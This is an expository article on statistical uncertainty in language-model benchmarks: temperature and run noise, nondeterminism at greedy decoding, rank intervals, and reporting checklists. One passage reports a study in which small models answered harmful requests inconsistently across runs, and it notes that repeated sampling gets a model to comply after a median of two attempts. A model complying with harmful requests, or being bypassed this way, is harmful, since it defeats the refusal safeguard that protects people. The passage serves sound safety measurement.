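At exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest logit. This is *greedy decoding*.

### Why a lower temperature should reduce run noise

Results vary most between runs on questions that the model solves about half of the time, since a success rate of *p* gives a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). On a true-or-false question with a one-token answer, for example, the correct token might have a probability of 70% at a temperature of 1, which gives a variance of 0.21. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability rises to 84.5% and the variance falls to 0.13. At zero, the model is always right and the variance is zero. If the correct token starts at 30% instead, its probability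 falls to 15.5% and then to zero, and the variance shrinks by the same amounts.

The effect of temperature is less regular for longer answers, because a model can reach the same result through different wordings. Suppose three openings, each with a probability of 20%, lead to the correct answer, and a fourth, with a probability of 40%, leads to a wrong one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the model's accuracy from 60% to 43% and raises the variance slightly, from 0.240 to 0.245. With greedy decoding, the model always takes the fourth opening and is always wrong.

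### Miller's objection

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, because this may only turn variance within questions into variance between them. The first of Miller's two examples is a true-or-false test with one-token answers. At a temperature of 1, the model's success rates on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6, for a total of 1/4.

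At zero, every success rate above one half becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0. The model now always solves half of the questions and never solves the others. There is no run noise left, but the variance between questions has tripled to 1/4, so the total is the same as before. The difference matters once the team averages several runs. With 100 questions, the standard errors in percentage points are:

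| Temperature | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

In the second example, the success rates at a temperature of 1 lie evenly between 1/3 and 1, with a mean of 2/3. Three quarters of them are above one half, so the mean score at zero is 3/4. The lower temperature has raised the score by 8 points without any change to the model. It has also increased the variance between questions from 1/27 to 3/16, about fivefold. (Miller prints 1/4 as the probability of a correct answer at zero, but the stated mean requires 3/4.)

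A general rule explains both examples. If answers score 0 or 1, the variance within questions is the mean of *p* minus the mean of *p*², and the variance between questions is the mean of *p*² minus the square of the mean. The *p*² terms cancel when the two are added, which leaves

total variance = mean score × (1 − mean score).

When a team uses one run to estimate performance on similar questions, temperature can change the standard error only by changing the mean score. Wang found a similar result for differences between models on CRUXEval, where the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8.

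The objection is weaker if the team cares only about these exact questions, because the variance between questions then doesn't matter. Even so, the result describes the model at the lower temperature, and Miller accepts changing the temperature only if the purpose is to study the model at that setting.

To reduce run noise without changing the mean, Miller recommends averaging several runs or using the token probabilities directly. If the correct token has a probability of 0.7, the question scores 0.7 without any sampling. In the first example, this cuts the variance from 1/4 to 1/12 in one pass, the same reduction as averaging unlimited runs. Using token probabilities works only when the answer is a single token with no reasoning before it, which rules out most tests of reasoning models and agents.

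### Experiments where a lower temperature gave steadier results

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small models on three sets of maths problems at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores. A model's average accuracy varied by up to 15 points across temperatures. Some of this difference is due to chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, eleven averages of ten runs each will typically span about 5 points even if temperature has no effect.

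They also varied *top-p*, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. Higher values generally improved accuracy and left stability about the same, so sampling from more tokens does not always make scores more variable.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, looked at single verdicts rather than benchmark scores. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each responded to 876 harmful requests, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the five labels were not all the same:

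| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Larsen also found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict of the five runs on 98.7% of requests at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. These figures overstate how often a new run would agree, because the single run is one of the five and helps decide the majority. If a model refuses a request exactly half of the time and complies the other half, a new run would match the majority of five earlier runs 50% of the time, but a run picked from those five would match it 69% of the time.

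Some of the changes in verdict come from the judge, which ran at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times to each of 154 requests, but the judge's labels were inconsistent for 9 of those requests.

A model's overall refusal rate varies much less between runs than its verdicts on individual requests, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Even at a temperature of 1, the labels for Llama imply that the refusal rate has a standard deviation of less than one percentage point across runs, if the requests vary independently. One run is therefore enough to estimate the refusal rate on these requests fairly precisely, but not to identify reliably which requests the model refuses.

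### Experiments where it did not

Bjarnason and colleagues compared the developers' recommended temperatures with zero in their coding experiment, which collected 60,000 attempts at tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across ten runs:

| Model | Agent program | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
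| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral 2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral 2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The standard deviation of the scores was never smaller at temperature zero than at the recommended temperature. Pooled over the six rows, it was 1.5 points at zero and 1.2 at the recommended temperatures. Ten runs per setting are too few to show that greedy decoding makes scores less stable, but the results make it unlikely that greedy decoding reduces the standard deviation by more than about a tenth. The recommended temperature for Devstral 2 was already so low that setting it to zero could remove little sampling variation.

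The runs at temperature zero differed in which tasks they solved, as well as in wording. With R2E-Gym, Devstral 2 solved 35% of the tasks in an average run, but about 60% at least once in five attempts.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) also found no reduction. It studied reasoning strategies, procedures that make a model work through a problem in several steps or search among possible solutions. Each configuration was run 30 times. The temperature test covered three strategies on three tasks, all with GPT-4.1 Nano, at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7.

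Two of the nine combinations provide no information because one always got a perfect score and the other always got zero. In the remaining seven, the middle half of the scores covered about as wide a range at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases a wider one. With 30 runs per setting, the standard deviations at the two temperatures must differ by a factor of about 1.45 to be significantly different, so the test could have missed a moderate reduction in variation in a single combination. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest that the remaining variation may come from the servers or from random choices within the strategies, which a lower temperature does not remove.

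### Why runs differ at a temperature of zero

With greedy decoding, the token can change only if the logits do. The logits can change because computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can affect the sum. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1000 and gets 1008, which rounds to 1010.

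To save time, servers process several requests together in a *batch*, and the other requests in the batch can affect the order of the additions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the token probabilities of four models change from run to run as a result. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. At a temperature of zero, such a change matters only when the two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities.

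*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times with greedy sampling and got 80 different outputs. All 1,000 outputs were identical when the lab used software that made the calculations independent of the batch. Settings that guarantee repeatable output can slow a server by about a third, and commercial services do not currently offer this guarantee.

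Near-ties are much more likely to affect long outputs. Suppose rounding changes one token in a thousand. A 10-token answer then has a 1% chance of containing a change, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance, and a 10,000-token answer is almost certain to contain one. Each later token depends on all the earlier ones, so a single change can alter everything that follows.

The coding agents' runs diverged even at a temperature of zero. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, two runs typically first differed at token 5 at a temperature of 1 and at token 56 at zero. Both points come very early in the output, so greedy decoding delayed the split only slightly. After the split, the runs could search different files and try different repairs. The run noise depends on how often the attempts succeed, not on whether a random draw or a rounding error caused the split.

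Output length explains part of the disagreement between the studies. Larsen limited responses to 512 tokens, and the first few words of a response may determine whether it is a refusal. But the maths models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested could write up to 32,768 tokens, and their scores were still steadier at low temperatures.

The way requests reach the server may explain the rest. A team that sends the same questions to its own server in the same order is likely to get similar batches each time. An agent's requests arrive at irregular times because it waits for its tools, and a commercial service also handles other customers' requests. The experiment by Pape and colleagues fits this explanation, since most of their backends returned the same score in all twelve greedy runs. The scores still differed between backends, perhaps because each backend resolves near-ties consistently but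 differently from the others.

### The small "repeat" share in ReasonBENCH

*ReasonBENCH* also reports a result that seems to show that rerun noise hardly matters. Potatmitis and colleagues split the variance of single-item scores into several parts. The part labelled "repeat" made up only 1.2% of the variance when they compared strategies and 0.6% when they compared models, and they conclude that rerun noise does not drive the variance.

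The repeat part of the variance measures only whether a whole run was better or worse than the average run. If chance affects each item independently, the lucky and unlucky results in a run mostly cancel out. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 items, the noise variance is 0.25 for a single item but only 0.0025 for the run's score. The repeat part would then contain about 1% of the run noise, and the other 99% would be in the *residual*, the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained.

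In *ReasonBENCH*, the residual variance, left after accounting for how well each strategy or model does on each item, was 24.8% of the total for strategies and 26.7% for models. This residual is mostly variation between runs of the same strategy or model on the same item, so run noise makes up about a quarter of the variance.

The tasks had 50 to 109 items. Independent noise of this size would produce a repeat share of about 0.3%. The published shares are two to four times as large, which may mean that some runs were better or worse as a whole.

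### Choosing a temperature for a comparison

Using one temperature for all methods rules out temperature differences as an explanation for score differences, but the result may hold only at that temperature. For example, DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding. With the R2E-Gym agent program, it beat Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points when each model used its recommended temperature, but lost by 3.1 points when both used zero. The 3.1-point gap is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to run noise. A team that tested only at zero would conclude that the extra training had made the model worse with this agent program.

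In *GYROval*, however, Didenko and colleagues found that the ranking of eleven models stayed largely the same at two temperatures. The test measures cultural values by asking models to choose between two legitimate courses of action. Each response is one such choice, so this is weak evidence about agents that work through a task in many steps.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model and then using that value on every task. This avoids penalising a method for a setting that doesn't suit it. The published evaluations they list used temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so scores copied from different papers may not be comparable.

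Tuning the temperature can also inflate a method's score by chance. Suppose a method has the same true score at all eleven temperatures, and the team averages ten runs at each, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. The highest of the eleven averages will exceed the true score by about 2.5 points on average. If the team tunes its own method this way but tests a rival at only one temperature, its method gets that advantage by chance. To prevent this, the team should try the same temperatures for every method, choose each method's best temperature on a separate set of questions, and then compare the methods using new runs.

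Testing at the temperature used in deployment shows what users of the finished product would get. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical applications because the models' decisions are more consistent there. Lowering the temperature in this case changes the product as well as the test, so the recommendation is compatible with Miller's advice.

A safety test at temperature 0 is less informative about a product that runs at temperature 1, where a user can repeat a request until the model complies. Larsen estimated that this would take a median of two attempts for requests with which a model had complied at least once in its 20 responses, across all temperatures.

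The three choices can produce different average ranks even when the scores change only slightly. In the invented table, B needs only 2 more points in the maths and code cells to rank first everywhere, and changing the temperature can shift scores by more than that. More runs would give more precise scores at each temperature, but they would not show which temperature the team should use.

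## How uncertain the ranks are across benchmarks and backbones

Noise changes a method's rank only where another method's score is close, so the uncertainty of an average rank depends on how many close scores the table contains. It also depends on whether a repeat of the study would use new runs, new backbones or new benchmarks.

### What a rerun does to the ranks

In each of the four maths and code cells of the invented table, A leads B by 1 point. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference has a standard error of 1.63 points. If the true lead is also 1 point, a rerun of one cell puts B ahead whenever chance lowers the measured lead by more than 1 / 1.63 = 0.61 standard errors, which happens 27% of the time. If the noise in the four cells is independent, the probability that A wins all four again is 0.73⁴, or 28%.

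| Runs per method | 1-point lead reverses | 2-point lead reverses | 4-point lead reverses | A keeps all four narrow wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 11% | 0.7% | 28% |
| 5 | 21% | 6% | 0.1% | 38% |
| 10 | 13% | 1% | almost never | 57% |
| 40 | 1% | almost never | almost never | 95% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team knows only the measured lead, not the true one. If it has no other information about the true lead, it has to allow for error in both the old and new measurements, and the chance of a reversal with three runs rises to 33%.

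The noise in the scores may also be correlated. If the team trains a model once and tests it on both maths and code, one unlucky training run can lower both scores. Reversals would then tend to happen together, so A would keep all four wins more often but also lose several at once more often.

Each reversal moves A down one place and B up one, which adds 0.33 to B's lead in average rank. In an average rerun, A would lose about one of the four cells, so its expected average rank is 2.18 and B's is 1.49, compared with the printed 2.00 and 1.67. B is very unlikely to lose first place by average rank in a rerun, but A could easily lose first place under the majority rules. A keeps its lead of four cells to two in only 28% of reruns, while the two methods win three cells each in 42% and B wins the majority in 30%.

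### Six cells or three benchmarks

More runs would settle which method is better where scores are close, but they wouldn't show how the methods rank on other benchmarks. For that, a repeat of the study would have to sample new benchmarks, which makes the benchmark the *unit of replication*. The invented table has six cells but only three benchmarks. Backbones X and Y answered the same safety questions under the same scoring rule, so anything unusual about that test affects both safety cells. B beats A by 20 points in each. The second result confirms that the first does not depend on the backbone, but it is not evidence of how B would compare with A on a second safety benchmark.

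The amount of independent evidence depends on how closely the backbones agree:

effective number of cells = number of cells / (1 + (backbones − 1) × correlation).

The correlation here is between the difference between two methods on one backbone and the same difference on another, calculated across benchmarks. For A and B it is exactly 1, so the six cells give only as much information as three independent ones. Adding ten more backbones that behaved the same way would add no information.

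The team can treat the benchmark as the unit by averaging the scores over the two backbones and then ranking the methods. The average ranks stay at 2.00, 1.67, 2.67 and 3.67, but the number of observations in the Friedman formula falls from six to three. This halves the statistic from 8.4 to 4.2, and the exact p-value is about 0.30. The critical difference grows from 1.91 to 2.71, which is more than the largest gap in the table, between B and D, so the Nemenyi test no longer separates any pair.

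The effect on the mean scores is larger still. These are 95% t intervals for B's lead over A:

| What a repetition would draw afresh | Lead in mean score |
|---|---|
| Runs in the same six cells | 6.0 ± 1.4 |
| Six cells, treated as independent | 6.0 ± 11.4 |
| Three benchmarks | 6.0 ± 30.1 |

All three intervals are calculated correctly, but they measure different kinds of uncertainty. A paper that reports the first interval and then recommends B for general use has not reported the uncertainty its readers care about.

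For a claim about new base models, each backbone counts as one observation, and the team has only two. C and A have the same mean score with X, and C leads by 1.3 points with Y, so the 95% interval for C's lead over A is 0.7 ± 8.5 points. B leads A by exactly 6.0 points with both backbones, so the same formula would give an interval of zero width. This absurd result comes from estimating a spread from two numbers.

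### Resampling benchmarks and fitting mixed models

The simplest remedy is to average over backbones first, which loses little when the backbones agree. Another is to bootstrap whole benchmarks, keeping the results of both backbones together in every draw. In the invented table, A has the best average rank in the 8 of 27 possible draws that omit the safety benchmark, and B has the best in the other 19. The 95% interval for A's average rank runs from 1 to 4, which is the whole scale. Resampling the six cells separately would give an interval of 1 to 3, which is too narrow. Even the wider interval is not very reliable, because three benchmarks are too few for a bootstrap, just as three runs are.

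Grouping does not always matter this much. The 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories. *SOTA or Luck?* estimated how much the top score on that leaderboard is inflated because it was selected as the highest. The estimate was 1.12 percentage points when tasks were resampled individually and 1.16 when tasks from the same repository were resampled together.

A *mixed-effects model* describes every score as a sum:

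score = overall mean + effect of the method + effect of the benchmark + noise.

A mixed-effects model treats the method effects as fixed quantities to estimate and the benchmark effects as random draws from a wider population. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fits such a model to the scores of eight language models in four harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools. Differences between benchmarks account for 75% of the variance in scores. The effects of the language models span a range 5.2 times as wide as those of the harnesses.

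This basic version corrects for differences in benchmark difficulty, but these affect all methods alike and cancel out when every method has a score on every benchmark. The problem in the invented table is that A is at a disadvantage only on safety. A model with one random effect per cell treats that pattern as independent noise and gives B a lead of 6.0 ± 6.6 points. Adding a random effect for each combination of method and benchmark widens the interval to ± 11.8. This is still narrower than the ± 30.1 calculated from A and B alone, because the model assumes that the gap between two methods varies equally across benchmarks for every pair, and A varies much more than the others.

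The results depend on which effects the statistical model includes. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats questions, and groups of related questions, as random effects. Miller's formulas for comparing two language models are special cases of this method. In a comparison of six language models on MMLU-Pro, the method changed which claims about the ranking the data supported, but the first attempt had specified the random effects incorrectly.

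Other studies let a method's effect depend on known conditions. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) includes interactions between the learning algorithm and dataset properties such as size. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) estimates how well each search model would do under each condition on a dataset of average difficulty. Condition-specific estimates are more useful than one overall effect to someone who knows which condition applies, but they require enough datasets of each kind.

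### When a method helps one backbone and harms another

Averaging over backbones can also hide the most important result. Suppose a new method adds 5 points to every score with backbone X and takes 5 points from every score with Y. Its average effect is zero, and its average rank would probably be near the middle. Teams using X should adopt the method and teams using Y should avoid it, but they couldn't tell from the average. Statisticians call this an *interaction* between method and backbone.

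*A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* reports a similar case in which the backbone is a search engine. MUGI, which adds model-written passages to a search query, raised the average score over nine datasets from 0.421 to 0.526 with BM25, an engine that matches words. With SPLADE, which already adds related words itself, MUGI lowered the average from 0.539 to 0.509. All ten rewriting methods had a lower average with SPLADE than the original query did. MUGI's average gain over the two engines is almost 0.04, which would mislead anyone who uses SPLADE.

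A study with several backbones can avoid this by reporting each one separately, as Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) do in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*. They asked whether a model is better prepared for a new kind of maths problem by training on problems on the same topic or on problems from another topic that share the method of solution. They trained five base models on each kind of training problem, with three training seeds, and tested them on four types of problem.

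Problems with the same method of solution gave better results on all five backbones. The advantage was largest for Qwen (16.2 percentage points), smallest for Gemma (8.2), and between 9 and 11 points for the other three. Compared with no extra training, however, problems on the same topic raised the accuracy of four models by roughly 2 to 7 points on average and lowered Qwen's by 6.3 points. The mean over all five would be positive and would hide Qwen's loss. A second experiment with different topics and methods of solution again found a gain for four models and a loss for Qwen, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

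Goudarzi and colleagues also note that their intervals exclude variation from training, because they average the results over the three seeds and then resample the test problems. They report the results for each seed separately, and all 15 combinations of model and seed favour the shared method of solution.

The paper describes the mean advantage of 10.8 points as a summary of its five models, not an estimate for models in general. If the five were a random sample of base models, the 95% interval would be 10.8 ± 3.9, but researchers choose backbones for their popularity and size. All 20 of the paper's comparisons across models and problem types favor the same method, but they come from only five backbones, which are too few for a two-sided sign test to reach significance.

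A method's lead can also differ between backbones by chance. With three runs per cell and a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between its lead with backbone X and its lead with backbone Y has a standard error of 2.3 points on one benchmark. The two leads must differ by about 4.6 points for the difference to be significant.

### How the choice of benchmarks changes the winner

The team in the invented example could easily have used only two benchmarks. A would have had the best average rank if they had chosen maths and code, and B if they had chosen safety and either of the others.

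In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the leaderboard scores of more than 55 models on the eight SuperGLUE tasks and ranked the models by mean score on every possible selection of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings.

The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark groups 19 image tasks into three categories, and a different one of 32 models won each category. Dehghani and colleagues ranked models separately on each of the five tasks in Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs. The model with the best overall score did not come first on any task.

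The models in the study are outdated, and many of those on SuperGLUE were variants of one architecture with similar scores. Some of the changes in order may therefore come from noise in the runs or the questions rather than real differences between tasks. The study ranked the scores without confidence intervals, so we can't tell from its rankings which changes are real.

### Rank confidence intervals

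A *rank confidence interval* gives the range of ranks that a method could truly have, given the noise in its score and its rivals' scores. The statistician Sture Holm, who devised the correction for multiple tests, described how to build one in 2013. With 1 as the best rank, the procedure for *k* methods is:

1. For every pair of methods, test in both directions whether one is better than the other.
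2. For each method, apply Holm's correction to the tests of whether its rivals are better, allowing a 2.5% chance of error. Do the same for the tests of whether its rivals are worse.
3. The method's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of rivals that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is *k* minus the number that are significantly worse.

On code with backbone X, methods A, B, C and D score 48, 47, 40 and 39. With three runs each, t-tests show that A and B both differ significantly from C and D, but there is no significant difference between A and B or between C and D. No method is significantly better than A and two are significantly worse, so A's rank interval runs from 1 to 4 − 2 = 2. B has the same interval, and C and D each get 3 to 4.

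This interval covers only reruns of one cell. To make a claim about benchmarks of this kind in general, the team would average over backbones and run the tests on the three benchmarks. B beats C by 5, 5.5 and 5.5 points and D by 10.5, 8.5 and 11.5. These margins are consistent enough to be significant in paired t-tests, so B's interval is 1 to 2, C's and D's are 2 to 4, and A's is 1 to 4. The t-tests assume that the differences are normally distributed, and three values are too few to check this. The Wilcoxon test doesn't need this assumption, but it can't reach significance with three benchmarks, so every method's interval would be 1 to 4.

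In *Ranking the scores of algorithms with confidence*, Foucart, Elskens and Decaestecker (2025) compared five ways of building such intervals on simulated scores for five or ten algorithms and 20 or 40 test cases. They recommend starting with the Iman-Davenport version of the Friedman test. If it finds no significant difference, every algorithm's interval covers all the ranks. Otherwise, one-sided Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction determine the intervals. This procedure kept false positives at or below 5% and detected more true differences than the Nemenyi test. But the simulated differences between algorithms were symmetrically distributed, as the Wilcoxon test assumes, and differences in real results may not be.

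Foucart and colleagues also say, too strictly, that algorithms with overlapping intervals can't be conclusively ranked. In the t-test example, B is significantly better than C, yet both intervals include rank 2 because A might be ahead of both or behind both. The test for a pair of methods is a better way to tell whether one beats the other than comparing their intervals.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails near ties

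A simpler approach, the bootstrap, is to resample the test cases, rank the methods each time and report the middle 95% of each method's ranks. This fails badly when methods are equally good. In simulations by Foucart and colleagues, it produced at least one false difference about 30% of the time with five equal methods and over 90% of the time with ten.

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) confirms the problem. Across a range of simulations, bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time when no methods were tied but only 66% when some were. Intervals built from pairwise tests covered them more than 98% of the time in both cases. The paper's definition of coverage is demanding, since a tied method's interval has to include every rank that the tied methods share.

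The bootstrap fails because it starts from the observed scores. Among ten equal methods, one will come first by luck, and it will also come first in most resamples. The interval for its rank covers all ten ranks only if the method comes last in enough resamples, which rarely happens.

*SOTA or Luck?* also uses the bootstrap but draws fewer tasks each time, 268 instead of 500 for SWE-bench Verified. Smaller samples are noisier, so a small observed lead has less influence on the resampled order. The two models tied for first place had 80% rank intervals of 1 to 6. The leading tier included 13 of the 173 models with 80% intervals and 24 with 95% intervals. The supporting theory assumes that the resample is a vanishingly small share of the data, but here it is more than half. The intervals also exclude variation between runs because they treat the models' recorded answers as fixed.

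### Subjects or prompts as the unit

The choice of unit of analysis can matter more than the choice of statistical test. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) show this in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, with results for 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They sampled 100 questions per subject from data that contain 100 wordings of the prompt. The average difference between two models is the same in every analysis, and only its estimated uncertainty changes.

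Treating all 570,000 combinations of subject, question and prompt as independent gave each model an interval with a single rank. The result was similar with prompts as the unit, which tests whether the order would hold under new wordings of the same questions. With subjects as the unit, the intervals were wider and overlapped. Three models, for example, could each have been fourth. To check whether this was only because there were fewer subjects than prompts, Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the prompt analysis with 57 prompts, and the intervals stayed narrow. The models' relative performance therefore varies more across subjects than across prompts, so testing more prompts does not make up for having few subjects.

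They also found 27 subjects on which at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. The order of the models on such a subject is mostly noise, but an average rank would give it as much weight as the order on a subject that clearly separates the models.

Some of the significant differences were too small to matter. In tests of whether one model was better by more than two percentage points, the intervals overlapped whichever unit was used.

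The 95% coverage in these analyses applies to each model separately. Someone who picks the winner after seeing the results needs *simultaneous coverage*, a 95% chance that all the intervals are correct at once. This requires applying Holm's correction to all the tests together, which makes the intervals wider.

### Rank prediction intervals

A rank confidence interval for an average over benchmarks narrows with more benchmarks, but a method's rank on a single new benchmark does not become more predictable in the same way. If a method is first on half of all benchmarks and last on the other half, testing it on a thousand of them will not reveal whether it will be first or last on the next one. A *rank prediction interval* gives a range for its rank on a new benchmark.

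In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini build one from the rank confidence intervals for the individual benchmarks. For each method, they sort the best possible ranks from all *N* benchmarks and, separately, the worst possible ranks. If *α* is the error allowed at this stage, they calculate

*m* = (*N* + 1) × *α* / 2, rounded down.

The prediction interval runs from the *m*-th lowest of the best possible ranks to the *m*-th highest of the worst possible ranks. If the new benchmark comes from the same population as the old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the *N* + 1 places in the sorted list. The chance that it falls outside the interval on a given side is therefore at most *m* / (*N* + 1), or *α*/2. Any error in the confidence intervals for the individual benchmarks adds to this chance.

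The method makes no assumption about how the ranks are distributed, but it needs many benchmarks. If *m* rounds down to zero, the interval simply runs from first place to last. To avoid this, *N* + 1 must be at least 2/*α*:

| Guaranteed coverage | Benchmarks needed if the ranks on each are known exactly | Benchmarks needed if each confidence interval has a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 4 |
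| 80% | 9 | 10 |
| 90% | 19 | 22 |
| 95% | 39 | 49 |

Few papers that introduce a new method test it on 39 benchmarks. Even with 39, the interval would run from the lowest result to the highest, so one unusual benchmark could make it very wide.

Neuhof and Benjamini illustrate the method with 44 models on the 51 datasets of TabArena. They allow an error of 5% for the individual datasets and 50% for the prediction, so the guaranteed coverage is at least 45%. In their simulations with the same 50% setting, coverage averaged between 69% and 99%, depending on the conditions. The intervals are still informative about some models. TabArena's Elo ratings place one version of the nearest-neighbour method above five other models, but the prediction intervals show all versions of that method consistently near the bottom.

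Two models can also have the same interval for different reasons, as CatBoost and RealMLP do in TabArena. CatBoost's ranks are uncertain on most individual datasets, while RealMLP's are precise on some, especially regression datasets, and uncertain on others. More data per dataset could narrow CatBoost's interval, but it would help less where a model's true rank changes from one dataset to the next.

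For the three benchmarks in the invented table and the same error rates, the prediction intervals are 1 to 4 for A, 1 to 2 for B, 2 to 3 for C and 3 to 4 for D. Their guaranteed coverage is also just 45%, and it holds only if the next benchmark is drawn at random from the same population as maths, code and safety. Researchers choose benchmarks by hand, so it is often unclear what that population is. The guarantee does not apply if the next benchmark tests translation, for example.

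## What papers report and what guidelines ask for

Readers can compare one method's lead over another with the variation between runs only if the paper reports the number of runs, which parts of the experiment each run repeated, and how much the scores varied. Conferences and government bodies now ask for much of this information, but their rules set no minimum number of runs, and published evaluations still differ widely in what they report.

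### Conference checklists

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a checklist for submitted papers in 2021. NeurIPS (2021) developed it with dozens of researchers and took some of the wording from an earlier reproducibility checklist. For 2026, NeurIPS asks whether a paper reports "error bars suitably and correctly defined" or other information about statistical significance. Authors should answer yes if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should also state:

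- which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the starting weights or the split between training and test data
- how they calculated the bars, and under what assumptions
- whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error

Authors decide how many runs to do, which test to use and how to combine benchmarks. Under a separate item on limitations, they should reflect on the scope of their claims if they used only a few datasets or runs.

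Authors can also answer "no", which is generally not grounds for rejection if they justify it, though NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist. They can properly justify a "no" by saying, for example, that error bars would take too much computation.

NeurIPS advises authors who have not verified that their errors are normal to report a "2-sigma" error bar rather than claim a 96% confidence interval. With few runs, that claim would be wrong even if the scores were normal, because a 96% interval requires a multiplier larger than two.

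In ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* for language processing papers, last updated for October 2024, authors state whether they report descriptive statistics such as error bars, and whether readers can tell if a result comes from a single run, the mean of several or the best of several. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten is on average 3 points above the mean, so a method reported by its best run would appear to beat an equally good method reported by its mean.

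ACL Rolling Review also asks for the number of test examples, because a small difference in accuracy may be significant on a large test set but not on a small one. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, as at NeurIPS, but papers that systematically leave out the justifications can be rejected without review.

The checklist suggests several kinds of error bar, which can give very different results. Repeating an experiment with new random seeds measures run noise. A Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact interval for a proportion, needs only one run and includes question noise. For a model that answers 62 of 100 questions correctly, this interval extends from 52% to 72%, while a bar of one standard deviation across three runs might extend only from 60% to 64%. Either would justify a "yes" on the checklist, so readers can't compare error bars across papers without checking what each one measures.

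NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, written for a 2021 conference on language processing, required authors to give the exact number of training and evaluation runs for results involving multiple experiments.

### Guidance from government bodies

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations of language models, and took comments on it until 31 March. One of the draft's three sections covers how to analyze and report results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

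NAAIMES, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, built on this draft in its July 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance recommends running each question several times and reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian equivalent. Evaluators should document and justify the sampling temperature and, where possible, use a power calculation to choose the number of questions. They should choose the number of runs by balancing precision against the budget.

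Evaluators should also tune prompts and settings on different questions from those used for the final results. NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. Separating the questions prevents inflated scores but makes the final score less precise. On a 100-question benchmark, the suggested split would leave 20 to 30 questions for the final evaluation, and the standard error of a single-run score of 62% would rise from 4.9 points to between 8.9 and 10.9. According to the guidance, the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of questions matters more.

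The guidance does not cover how to interpret the results, so evaluators have to decide for themselves how large a lead they need to call one model better.

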